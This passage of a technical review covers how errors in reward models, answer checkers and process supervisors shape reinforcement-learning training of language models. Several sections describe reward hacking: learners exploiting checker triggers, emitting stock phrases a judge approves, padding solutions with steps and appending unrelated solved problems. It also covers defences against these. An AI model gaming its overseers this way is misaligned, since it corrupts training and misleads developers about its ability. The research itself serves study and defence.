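| First push, correct scores | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Score with the mistake | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| First push, with the mistake | 0.095 | −0.05 | −0.015 |

When the scores are correct, the average score is 0, so each answer's advantage equals its score. The excellent answer's logit rises, but the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the excellent answer becomes less likely even though it has the highest score.

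Later updates make this worse. As the bad answers disappear, the average climbs towards 0.8, and the excellent answer's advantage shrinks from 1 towards 0.2. Its probability also falls, so both factors in its push get smaller. When the mediocre answer reaches 96%, the excellent one is down to about 1%. It eventually falls to around 0.02%, where its push is over a thousand times weaker than at the start. Because the excellent answer still scores above the average, it eventually recovers, but very slowly.

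With the mistaken score, the average starts at −0.9 and only the excellent answer scores above it. Its probability rises from the first update and takes less than a thousandth as long to pass 50% as it does with the correct scores.

The general theorem compares how long training takes under the two overseers when the excellent answer starts with a small probability p. The time grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with correct scores but no faster than 1/p with the mistake, so the gap grows without limit as p shrinks. Measuring reward variance at the start would not reveal the problem, because in the example it is higher with the correct scores (0.82) than with the mistake (0.19). With the correct scores, it collapses only once the model almost always gives the mediocre answer.

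The proof assumes exact gradients, although simulations with sampled answers gave similar results. It also assumes that reinforcing or penalizing one answer doesn't directly change the logits of the others. This second assumption matters because, as Shang and colleagues show, reinforcing a mediocre answer can also help an excellent one if the two are alike. Scoring the mediocre answer low can then keep the learner from ever reaching the excellent one. A developer therefore can't improve an overseer simply by having it mark down every mediocre answer.

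### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy can be adjusted to leave out some of the harmless errors. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy counts an example as correct if

$$\max_k r(y_k^-)\;<\;\max\{\,r(y^+),\;\bar r\,\},$$

where y⁺ is the good answer, the y⁻ are the worse ones and r̄ is the average score of the learner's own answers to the prompt. A worse answer that outscores the good one counts as an error only if it also reaches the learner's average. Estimating that average took ten sampled answers per prompt.

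They tested the measure by training four learners with each of 13 reward models, using ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the rise in true reward.

| Learner | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

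The new measure helped for the two Llama learners and made almost no difference for the others. With only 13 reward models, a correlation needs to be about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of these correlations comes close. The two measures barely differ for the Qwen learner because the untrained model's answers scored so low that almost every stored answer beat their average.

Neither accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the harm done by one small reward model from the InternLM2 family. It ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, better than seven of the other 12 reward models, and its harm-aware accuracy for the 1B Llama learner was 85.0%. Yet training with it lowered that learner's true reward by 1.945, while every other reward model raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. It also made the Qwen learner worse, but it was the best of all 13 reward models for training OLMo.

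Giving less weight to improbable answers, as the theory suggests, did not consistently improve the predictions. Measuring accuracy on *RewardBench 2* instead of the training prompts made them worse and turned the correlations negative. Harm-aware accuracy is easy enough to report alongside ordinary accuracy, but the evidence does not support using it to choose an overseer.

### When partial credit holds a learner back

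Partial credit can give the learner a signal on problems it never fully solves, but it also gives middling scores to answers the learner may already write often. If the goal is a fully correct answer, giving those scores is the stalling error from the table above.

Shang and colleagues tested this by adding two checkable instructions to each prompt, such as a rule about how the answer must begin. One overseer gave half a point for each instruction the answer followed, while the other gave one point only if the answer followed both. They trained Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO on 96 answers per prompt.

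When the learner found both instructions about equally easy at the start, both reward schemes tended to work. When one was noticeably easier, partial credit could lead the learner to master the easy instruction and never learn the other. With the all-or-nothing reward, the learner could learn both, but only if it happened to write enough fully correct answers early on. In about half the runs it did not, and it learned neither. Llama and OLMo learners also stalled in this way under partial credit. In some exceptions, though, the learner quickly learned both instructions under partial credit despite unequal starting points.

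The share of the learner's answers that are fully correct at the start is therefore worth measuring first. If it is 1%, a group of 96 answers has a 62% chance of containing at least one that is fully correct, which gives an all-or-nothing reward something to reinforce. If it is close to zero, partial credit may be the only source of signal. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which, for learners that started near zero, partial credit followed by a switch to all-or-nothing rewards did better than all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

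### Random errors and the factor J

For a checker that marks answers right or wrong, the simplest errors are random. Suppose it approves each wrong answer with probability f₊, the false positive rate, and rejects each correct one with probability f₋, the false negative rate, regardless of what the answer looks like. A correct answer then gets an average mark of 1 − f₋ and a wrong one gets f₊. The difference between them is

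$$J=1-f_+-f_-.$$

If the learner is right with probability p, its average mark is f₊ + Jp. Subtracting this from the marks for correct and wrong answers gives their average advantages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,|\,\text{correct}]=J(1-p),\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\,|\,\text{wrong}]=-Jp.$$

A perfect checker would give 1 − p to right answers and −p to wrong ones, so random errors multiply the signal by J. If J is positive, the learner improves more slowly. If J is zero, the marks contain no information, and if J is negative, they push the learner towards wrong answers. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor. If the checker flips 10% of its marks and the learner succeeds 20% of the time, J is 0.8, but the standardised signal falls to 73% of its normal size.

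Unlike accuracy, J does not depend on the mix of correct and wrong answers in a test set. A checker that approves everything has a J of zero whatever the mix. But J is still a rate, and checkers that make different kinds of errors can have the same J. When half the answers in a test set are correct, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so the two 90% accurate checkers compared at the start both have a J of 0.8, although one errs only by rejecting correct answers and the other only by approving wrong ones.

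Gupta and Joshi bring together the main experiments on random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped all the marks on a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% with correct marks. The average J was 0.2, yet the model made 95% of the gain it made with correct marks. With half the questions flipped, it learned nothing, as J = 0 predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

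False positives can harm training slightly more than false negatives, even when J is equal. Gupta and Joshi cite *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on programming tasks with J fixed at 0.3. The learner scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* compares how much harm the same faulty checkers do in training and in best-of-32 selection. The learner, a 1-billion-parameter model, was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training runs.

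| Checker | Accuracy after training | Share of the gain kept | Accuracy of best of 32, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 44.4% | 100% | 77.2% |
| 10% of marks flipped | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% | 53.1% |
| 30% of marks flipped | – | 61%, 83% | 28.7% |
| Checks only the format | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% | 21.3% |
| None | 18.3% | 0% | 20.9% |

The selection results come from a different set of questions, and the shares for 30% come from an earlier point in training. Even so, random errors clearly did much more damage to selection than to training. If one of 32 answers is correct, a checker that flips 10% of its marks approves an average of 0.9 correct answers and 3.1 wrong ones, so the answer it selects is usually wrong. Training averages the marks over thousands of answers, so many of the errors cancel. The paper's explanation is that GRPO's standardisation removes J exactly, but this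 does not hold for marks of 0 and 1, because flipped marks are still 0 or 1 and their standard deviation does not shrink along with J.

The format-only checker approved every correct answer and about 93% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.07. Its errors were also systematic, so the learner could earn nearly full marks by perfecting the format, and it did so in 97% of its answers.

### Errors that the learner can exploit

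Averaging does not remove an error that the model being trained can learn to trigger. Researchers knew about this kind of reward hacking in learned reward models well before they studied answer checkers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023).

A checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to what its errors will do later. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it approves any answer containing a certain phrase. The learner is right 60% of the time and uses the phrase in one answer per thousand. The checker then misjudges about 0.04% of answers, and J is 0.999. But answers with the phrase always score 1, while the average score is 0.6, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the checker approves everything, J is zero, and training no longer rewards correctness.

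This is compatible with Shang and colleagues' proof that errors on improbable answers hardly matter, because their guarantee holds only for a limited training time. Also, in a real language model, different answers can share a phrase, so reinforcing one answer makes that phrase more likely in the others.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in a checker for arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrong approvals triggered by a single word cut the learner's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage was greater when the trigger was more common at the start and when it gave a larger advantage. The learner did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. If answers with such a trigger are otherwise wrong, using it earns less reward on average than trying to solve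 the problem once the learner is right more than half the time.

Overseers in ordinary use have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a learner that ended up giving the same stock phrase, with no solution, in 94% of its answers because a language-model judge approved it. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Learners have also exploited process reward models. Whether a learner finds a weakness depends partly on the learner, because training can reinforce a trigger only if the learner sometimes produces it by chance.

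Other errors follow a pattern but give the learner nothing to exploit. Incomplete tests for programming tasks raised one learner's training score by 8.37 points, but its results on separate tests changed by only 0.20. Wrong answer keys did more damage. Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with the learner's own wrong answers in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Gupta and Joshi report a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of the keys replaced and 9.8 points with all replaced.

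The type of overseer gives a first clue about which errors to expect. Checkers that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while language-model judges more often approve wrong ones, though there are exceptions in both groups. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and approved no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and approved 33.6% of wrong ones.

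Known defences against exploitation work only partly. In one study, retraining a judge on the triggers that a search had found prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found other triggers that fooled the retrained judges in 9% to 31% of cases. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a trusted one. Using the trusted checker every ten steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps. Debate, in which an opposing model can point out the trick, is another possible defence.

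### The same errors at different rates

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong rubric judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions and checked the judges' verdicts with three leading models.

| Judge | Subject | Agreement with the reference judges | False positives | False negatives |
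|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-oss 120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-oss 120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

With the weak judge, wrong credits became more frequent during training in both medicine and science, where they rose from 63% to 75% of newly credited criteria in science. With the strong judge, they stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects. On HealthBench, the learner trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and later lost a quarter of its gain. The learner trained with the strong judge had reached 0.316 by the last checkpoint and was still improving.

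Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three groups of roughly equal size: the answer met only part of a criterion, never stated what it was credited for, or made only a loosely related point. Both judges made these errors in almost the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. Here the error rate made the difference in training, although each condition had only one run.

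Even with the strong judge, training made the medical learner's answers longer, less relevant and less accurate, though more complete. The reference judges preferred the trained learner to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% penalised mistakes or unwanted content. A judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would still have encouraged longer answers, so measuring its errors against the rubric would not have revealed this problem.

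Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They show the learner the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the learner absorbs the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising.

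### Precision against recall

If wrong approvals are the more dangerous errors, an overseer that approves less often but more accurately should teach better. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to mathematics problems without answer keys. The learner writes eight answers, and a program tries to prove the most common one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the proof succeeds, the answers that match the proven one earn a reward.

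The Lean pipeline approved 88.0% of correct answers, and 84.5% of its approvals were right. A language-model judge approved 96.1% of correct answers, but only 75.9% of its approvals were right. The pipeline makes mistakes because a model must first translate the problem into Lean, and if the translation is bad, a valid proof doesn't show whether the answer to the original question is correct.

*JURY-RL* beat the language-model judge with all three learners, by 1.0 to 2.3 points averaged across nine benchmarks. But when no proof succeeds, the method also penalises the most common answer and shares out small rewards among the others. When these cases earned no reward, the Lean pipeline beat the judge with only one of the three learners.

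| Learner | Language-model judge | Lean, no reward without proof | Lean, reward for the majority without proof | Full *JURY-RL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 33.98 | 33.48 | 28.26 | 35.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 30.88 | 30.63 | 30.55 | 31.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.61 | 43.23 | 34.16 | 43.90 |

The comparison therefore gives little support to precision itself, and it does not separate precision from J. If half the checked answers were correct, J would be about 0.72 for the Lean pipeline and 0.66 for the judge. The clearest result is that rewarding the majority answer when no proof succeeded damaged training. Those wrong approvals favoured answers that the learner already preferred, and both Qwen learners fell to 0% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

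### Improvement from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards ignore the answer, so they have a J of zero and should teach the model nothing. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

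Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one update can move a token's probability. They argue that clipping strengthens the model's existing tendencies, and that this model's tendency to reason in the style of computer code helps in mathematics. Another group suspects that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the result. It reports gains from random rewards in other model families too, and attributes them to the strength of the starting model.

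The dispute remains open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The dispute affects much of the evidence in this field, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. It casts less doubt on Lv and colleagues' result with 40% of questions flipped than on most, because their Qwen learner gained nothing when 50% were flipped. A developer can guard against the problem by adding a run with random rewards and testing on problems published after the learner's training data. If random rewards produce most of the gain, the developer can learn little about the overseer from the experiment.

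### Where the rate still decides

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate. The evidence for this is good in tests that plant errors in answer checkers. One Qwen learner lost four points when the checker marked 40% of questions backwards, while wrong approvals tied to one word destroyed another learner's accuracy. The evidence is thinner outside such controlled tests, and the rate still matters in several situations.

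Random errors most often lower a model's final performance because the training budget is fixed. They slow learning, so a run that stops on schedule ends at a lower level. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), that used a fixed number of passes, a KL penalty and no clipping. Randomly flipping the feedback lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Under a KL penalty, longer training may not make up the difference, as with the closely spaced scores described earlier.

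The error rate also matters when overseers make similar mistakes, as Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges did. Another study in the survey found that judges that were at most 81% accurate left the learner worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. As with benchmark scores, these figures are not general thresholds.

A developer therefore needs to look at what the wrong approvals have in common, as well as measuring both error rates. A sample taken before training can easily miss a rare trigger for these approvals. If the trigger appears in one answer per thousand, a sample of 400 answers has a 67% chance of containing no examples. If a phrase or format spreads quickly during training while the overseer's score rises, the developer has reason to stop and check the answers containing it against trusted labels.

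## Choosing how fine the feedback should be: process supervisors

Even an error-free verdict on a whole answer contains little information. When a checker rejects a twelve-step solution, GRPO penalizes all twelve steps equally, although eleven may be sound. A process supervisor grades each step separately, so training can discourage the step where the solution went wrong and leave the others alone. It can also provide a training signal when every sampled answer fails and the answer checker gives them all the same mark.

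*The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a scale from fine to coarse feedback, on which the learner gets a label every k steps. Almost every step has a label when k is 1, and only the final result has one when k is at least the length of the solution.

Finer feedback does not help if every step the learner might write gets the same grade. Suppose the learner sometimes begins a solution by restating the question and sometimes by finding the substitution that solves it. Both steps are valid, so a supervisor that judges only validity is right to approve both, but its feedback gives the learner no reason to prefer the substitution.

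Early process supervisors judged whether each step was valid. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used a large process reward model to label solutions to mathematics problems, then trained smaller reward models on different versions of the labels. The reward model trained on step labels was better at picking a correct solution out of 500 than those trained on whole-answer labels, at every amount of data tested. The experiment tested how well the reward models selected solutions, not how well they worked for training a model to write them.

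### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed measuring something else. They reward a step by how much it changes a second model's chance of finishing the solution correctly. They call the second model the prover, but "finisher" describes its job better. If q_h is the finisher's chance of reaching the right answer from the first h steps, the reward for step h is

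$$A^{\mu}_h=q_h-q_{h-1},$$

where μ stands for the finisher. This is an advantage in the sense used earlier, but for one step and from the finisher's point of view.

The choice of finisher decides whether the reward is informative. The table shows one valid step as three different finishers might score it.

| Finisher | Chance of success before the step | Chance after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
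| Very strong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Very weak | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A very strong finisher would have found the step anyway, and a very weak one cannot use it, so only a middling finisher produces feedback that reinforces the step.

Earlier automatic methods used the chance of success, q_h, as the reward. This credits a step for whatever came before it. With the very strong finisher in the table, the useful step and a step that only restated the question would both receive 0.95. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a search program that keeps only the most promising partial solutions. Ranking by q_h keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 from a good starting point and discards one that raised it by 0.20 from a worse starting point.

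The learner cannot usefully serve as its own finisher. In Setlur and colleagues' method, the total reward for a step is the learner's own chance of success after it plus α times the finisher's progress, where α is a chosen weight. If the finisher is the learner, this becomes

$$q_h+\alpha\,(q_h-q_{h-1}).$$

The term q_{h−1} is the same whichever step the learner writes next, so it doesn't affect the average update. The average update is then 1 + α times the update from outcome rewards alone, so it points in the same direction.

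A good finisher's progress rewards must differ enough between the steps the learner might write next. They must also correlate with the learner's own progress, because a step that only the finisher can build on doesn't help the learner. These two requirements match those for scores on whole answers, which must be spread out and mostly right.

A finisher that meets these conditions can be weaker than the learner, or it can be the learner itself given K tries and counted as successful if any of them is correct. If the learner's chance of success is p, this second finisher's chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 0.10 to 0.20. With one try the reward is 0.10, with four it is 0.25, and with 32 it falls to 0.03 because the finisher nearly always succeeds either way. Setlur and colleagues likewise found that values of K above 1 but not too large worked best.

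Measuring progress takes a lot of compute, because the finisher must complete the solution many times from each step. For the middling finisher in the table, eight completions before the step and eight after it give an estimated reward with a standard error of about 0.24, nearly as large as the true value of 0.30. Setlur and colleagues therefore train a separate model, a process advantage verifier, to predict progress. Training averages out much of this noise, and the verifier can score new steps without completions.

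They tested these verifiers on mathematics with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with the verifiers needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with outcome reward models, which score only complete answers, and ended more than 6% more accurate. Search with the verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than with outcome reward models and used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. Earlier automatic process rewards had improved reinforcement learning by only 1% to 2%. The sample comparison excludes the completions needed to train the verifier.

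### Three tests that disagree

Developers can judge a process reward model by how well it finds errors, how well it picks the best of several answers, or how well the learner it trains performs. The usual test of finding errors is *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions by 12 models. Human experts have marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there is none. The score uses the F1 formula given earlier, but replaces precision and recall with the share of flawed solutions in which the overseer finds the first error and the share of correct solutions in which it finds none.

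In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared this score with training results. They built two process reward models from the same 14-billion-parameter model, without answer keys. One gives only a verdict on each step and on the whole answer, while the other writes out its reasons before each verdict. They used each overseer to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, then tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems. The last column averages 16 samples per problem, so it depends less on chance than the single-answer results.

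| Overseer | *ProcessBench* score | Learner's accuracy, one answer | Learner's accuracy, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step verdicts only | 67.5 | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Step verdicts with reasons | 65.7 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| Answer checker with key | – | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| No reinforcement learning | – | 34.5% | 34.6% |

The overseer that was better at finding errors produced the worse learner. One likely reason is that the reward in these runs was only the final verdict on the whole answer. *ProcessBench* measures whether an overseer can locate the first error, and this reward doesn't use that location. Random rewards gave no improvement, so these gains have a different cause from the puzzling ones described earlier for this Qwen model.

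Process reward models can also rank differently on finding errors than on picking the best answer. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) trained process reward models on the same 80,000 solutions with different step labels. One set of labels measured progress, using Setlur and colleagues' formula. Another measured how much a step made a language model favour the right answer over wrong ones. The model trained on progress labels was better at finding errors on *ProcessBench*, averaging 36.6 against 34.6, but worse at picking the best of eight answers on MATH-500, with 47.2% against 50.4%. Labels based only on the chance of success did worst on both tests, with 27.7 and 45.4%, which supports the argument for measuring progress. Lee and colleagues did not use any of these models to train a learner.

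*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed both measures over several rounds of training a small model and its process supervisor in turn. To save computation, the method treats the largest drop in the supervisor's step scores as the probable first error. The small model then completes the solution from just before and just after that point. Labelling every step would take far more work, since 10,000 problems with ten solutions each and eight steps per solution contain 800,000 steps.

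Over the rounds, the process supervisors became better at judging steps but worse at picking the best of at least 50 answers, while the learner, Qwen2.5-0.5B, rose from 37.0% to 41.6% on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues conclude that best-of-N selection is an unreliable test of process supervisors. The learner improved as step accuracy rose, but this does not show that one caused the other, since both could rise with more training. They also excluded solutions with a wrong step but a right answer from their step test, although judging steps and judging answers differ most on such solutions.

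Training without step labels lowered the learner's final score by only about two points, to 39.7%. Ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards took the same learner to 46.2%, well above *SAPO*, but did worse than *SAPO* with the Llama and Gemma learners.

### How step rewards go wrong when they add up

A training method has to combine the grades for many steps. The obvious way is to add them, but then the learner can raise its reward without solving more problems. If every valid step earns one point, a solution in 19 steps earns 19 points, and the same solution split into 39 smaller steps earns 39. If most steps lose points instead, the learner does best by stopping early.

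Averaging does not remove the problem, because a solution with one wrong step has 94.7% of its steps right if it has 19 steps and 97.4% if it has 39. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that was 60% final verdict and 40% share of correct steps. Their learner began splitting simple arithmetic into tiny steps, and one problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 later. With one wrong step, going from 19 to 39 steps adds only about 0.01 to this reward. But when all the answers in a group get the same verdict, only the share of correct steps differs, and GRPO's standardisation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages.

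Another scheme gave each step a reward of +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps. The learner put its whole solution into a single step, which earned the full point. Learners could also exploit the final verdict when there were no rules about format. They attached an unrelated problem that they could already solve, and the overseer graded that one. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Allowing only one final answer, with no text after it, prevented this.

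Progress rewards have a built-in defence against padding. Over a whole solution of H steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}(q_h-q_{h-1})=q_H-q_0.$$

Extra steps that change nothing add nothing to the total progress. But crediting each step with all the progress from that step onward would remove the benefit of measuring progress. The sum from step h to the end is the final result minus q_{h−1}, and q_{h−1} does not depend on what the learner writes at step h, so the average update is the same as with outcome rewards. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own progress, alongside the outcome reward. Their trained verifier could still reward padding if it consistently overestimated the progress of filler.

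Another remedy is to score a solution by its worst step. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets 0.2, and adding steps can't raise that. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues argue for this rule in *Stop Summation* (2025). The rule keeps a learner from padding its solution but not from stopping early, because leaving out the weakest step raises the score. Training therefore still needs a check that the solution reaches an answer.

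Multiplying the step scores should, in principle, similarly discourage padding, because each extra score below 1 lowers the product. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tried this in *VeriGate* with a public process reward model, and the reward rose quickly while correctness barely changed. High-scoring wrong answers tended to have more words and more steps than low-scoring ones. The process reward model apparently scored the wordy, orderly style highly enough to outweigh the penalty for extra steps.

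### Using step scores only when the answer checker is silent

Agrawal and colleagues' own method limits when the process reward model influences training. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the learner trains only on the answer checker's marks. If every answer is wrong, it trains on the process reward model's step scores instead. All-wrong groups are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learner failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and one pass of ordinary GRPO reduced this only to 39.9%.

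In an all-wrong group, the method adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps in the same answer. It then standardises these sums over every step in the group. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter learner's average accuracy on six mathematics tests with different parts of the method.

| Reward | When the step scores apply | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | Never | 24.8% |
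| Product of step scores, one number per answer | Always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, one number per answer | Only if all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, with later steps added | Always | 21.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, later steps ignored | Only if all answers fail | 25.3% |
| Separate credit for each step, with later steps added | Only if all answers fail | 27.8% |

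Most of the improvement comes from restricting the step scores to failed groups. This gains 1.9 points over the answer checker even when each answer gets a single number, and separate credit for each step adds another 1.1. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for this learner and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, reached 26.6%, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little.

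The sums can also reward padding. Suppose two wrong answers have two and four steps, and every step scores 0.5. The sums are 1.0 and 0.5 for the short answer, and 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the long one. After standardisation, the long answer's first step gets an advantage of +1.72 and the short answer's first step gets −0.16, although no step is better than any other. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group has no effect on training, but lengthening one answer changes only that answer's sums. The restriction to failed groups limits the damage.

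Scoring a learner with a second process reward model can reveal whether the learner is exploiting the first. The learner trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the process reward model it trained with, but only 0.03 under a different one. The learner trained with the full method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively.

Rahman and colleagues kept the step verdicts throughout but gave them a smaller role. One scheme combined the advantages, weighting the final verdict at 80% and the steps at 20%. It averaged 41.2% on three sets of problems, almost the same as the 41.1% from the final verdict alone. Another scheme averaged 44.0%. It passed an answer's advantage on to a step only if the step's verdict agreed with that advantage, so training reinforced the sound steps of good answers, discouraged the faulty steps of bad answers and ignored the rest. Without a penalty on the number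 of steps, this scheme also led to padding, because the overseer missed most errors in very long solutions.

### Checking the reasoning and rewarding the answer

An overseer can examine the steps of a solution without grading each one separately. To avoid reinforcing lucky guesses, *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards an answer only if the result is correct and the reasoning supports it. In a sample of model solutions to university-level science problems, human annotators found that 17% reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and an overseer that checks only the final answer would reinforce all of these.

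They used PPO to train each of two Qwen3 base models twice, with GPT-oss 120B as the overseer. The overseer checked only the result in one run and checked the reasoning as well in the other. Checking the reasoning too raised the 8-billion-parameter learner's average over seven tests from 37.12% to 41.70%, and the 14-billion-parameter learner's from 43.15% to 47.07%. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller learner went from 21.0% to 29.6%. The larger learner did worse on one test, falling from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge.

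The same study includes a benchmark of 2,530 solutions that experts labelled for result and reasoning. Wang and colleagues used five language models from it as overseers. The table also includes Math-Verify, a program that compares only final answers.

| Overseer | Benchmark accuracy | Lucky guesses caught | 8B learner | 14B learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 81.6% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
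| GPT-oss 20B | 79.7% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.3% | 29.4% | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.2% | 22.1% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 73.3% | 4.7% | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Math-Verify | 65.9% | – | 35.0% | 39.1% |

Across the five language models, benchmark accuracy explained 93.7% of the variation in the smaller learner's results and 92.0% in the larger one's. This is the strongest evidence so far that a benchmark can predict teaching usefulness, which makes sense because this benchmark tests the same verdict that serves as the reward. But with only five models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Including Math-Verify lowers the explained share to 59% for the smaller learner and 85% for the larger. The smaller learner did slightly better with Math-Verify than with the two weakest language models, even though those models had higher benchmark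 accuracy.

GPT-oss 120B improved training even though it missed more than half of the lucky guesses. But checking the reasoning with a weak model was worse than not checking it. The smaller learner reached 34.4% when Qwen3 4B checked both the result and the reasoning, compared with 37.1% when GPT-oss 120B checked only the result.

### What theory requires of outcome feedback

It seems obvious that a learner needs more data if it sees only final results. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the disadvantage is limited. They consider a fixed collection of n solutions by an earlier model, each with only its total reward. They fit a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals, much as one could work out the price of each item in a shop from many receipts that show only totals. The fitted rewards then replace the missing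 step labels. For any learner π, the error is at most of the order

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

J(π) is the learner's true average reward, and J_r̂(π) is its average under the fitted rewards. H is the number of steps, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of how often the learner takes that step in that situation to how often the earlier model did.

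The advance is that C is a ratio for single steps. A simpler argument would need the same ratio for whole solutions, which can be enormous. If the learner is twice as likely as the earlier model to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole solution. The ratio for single steps can be far smaller because many solutions may pass through the same situation. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between outcome and process feedback probably comes from the training algorithms.

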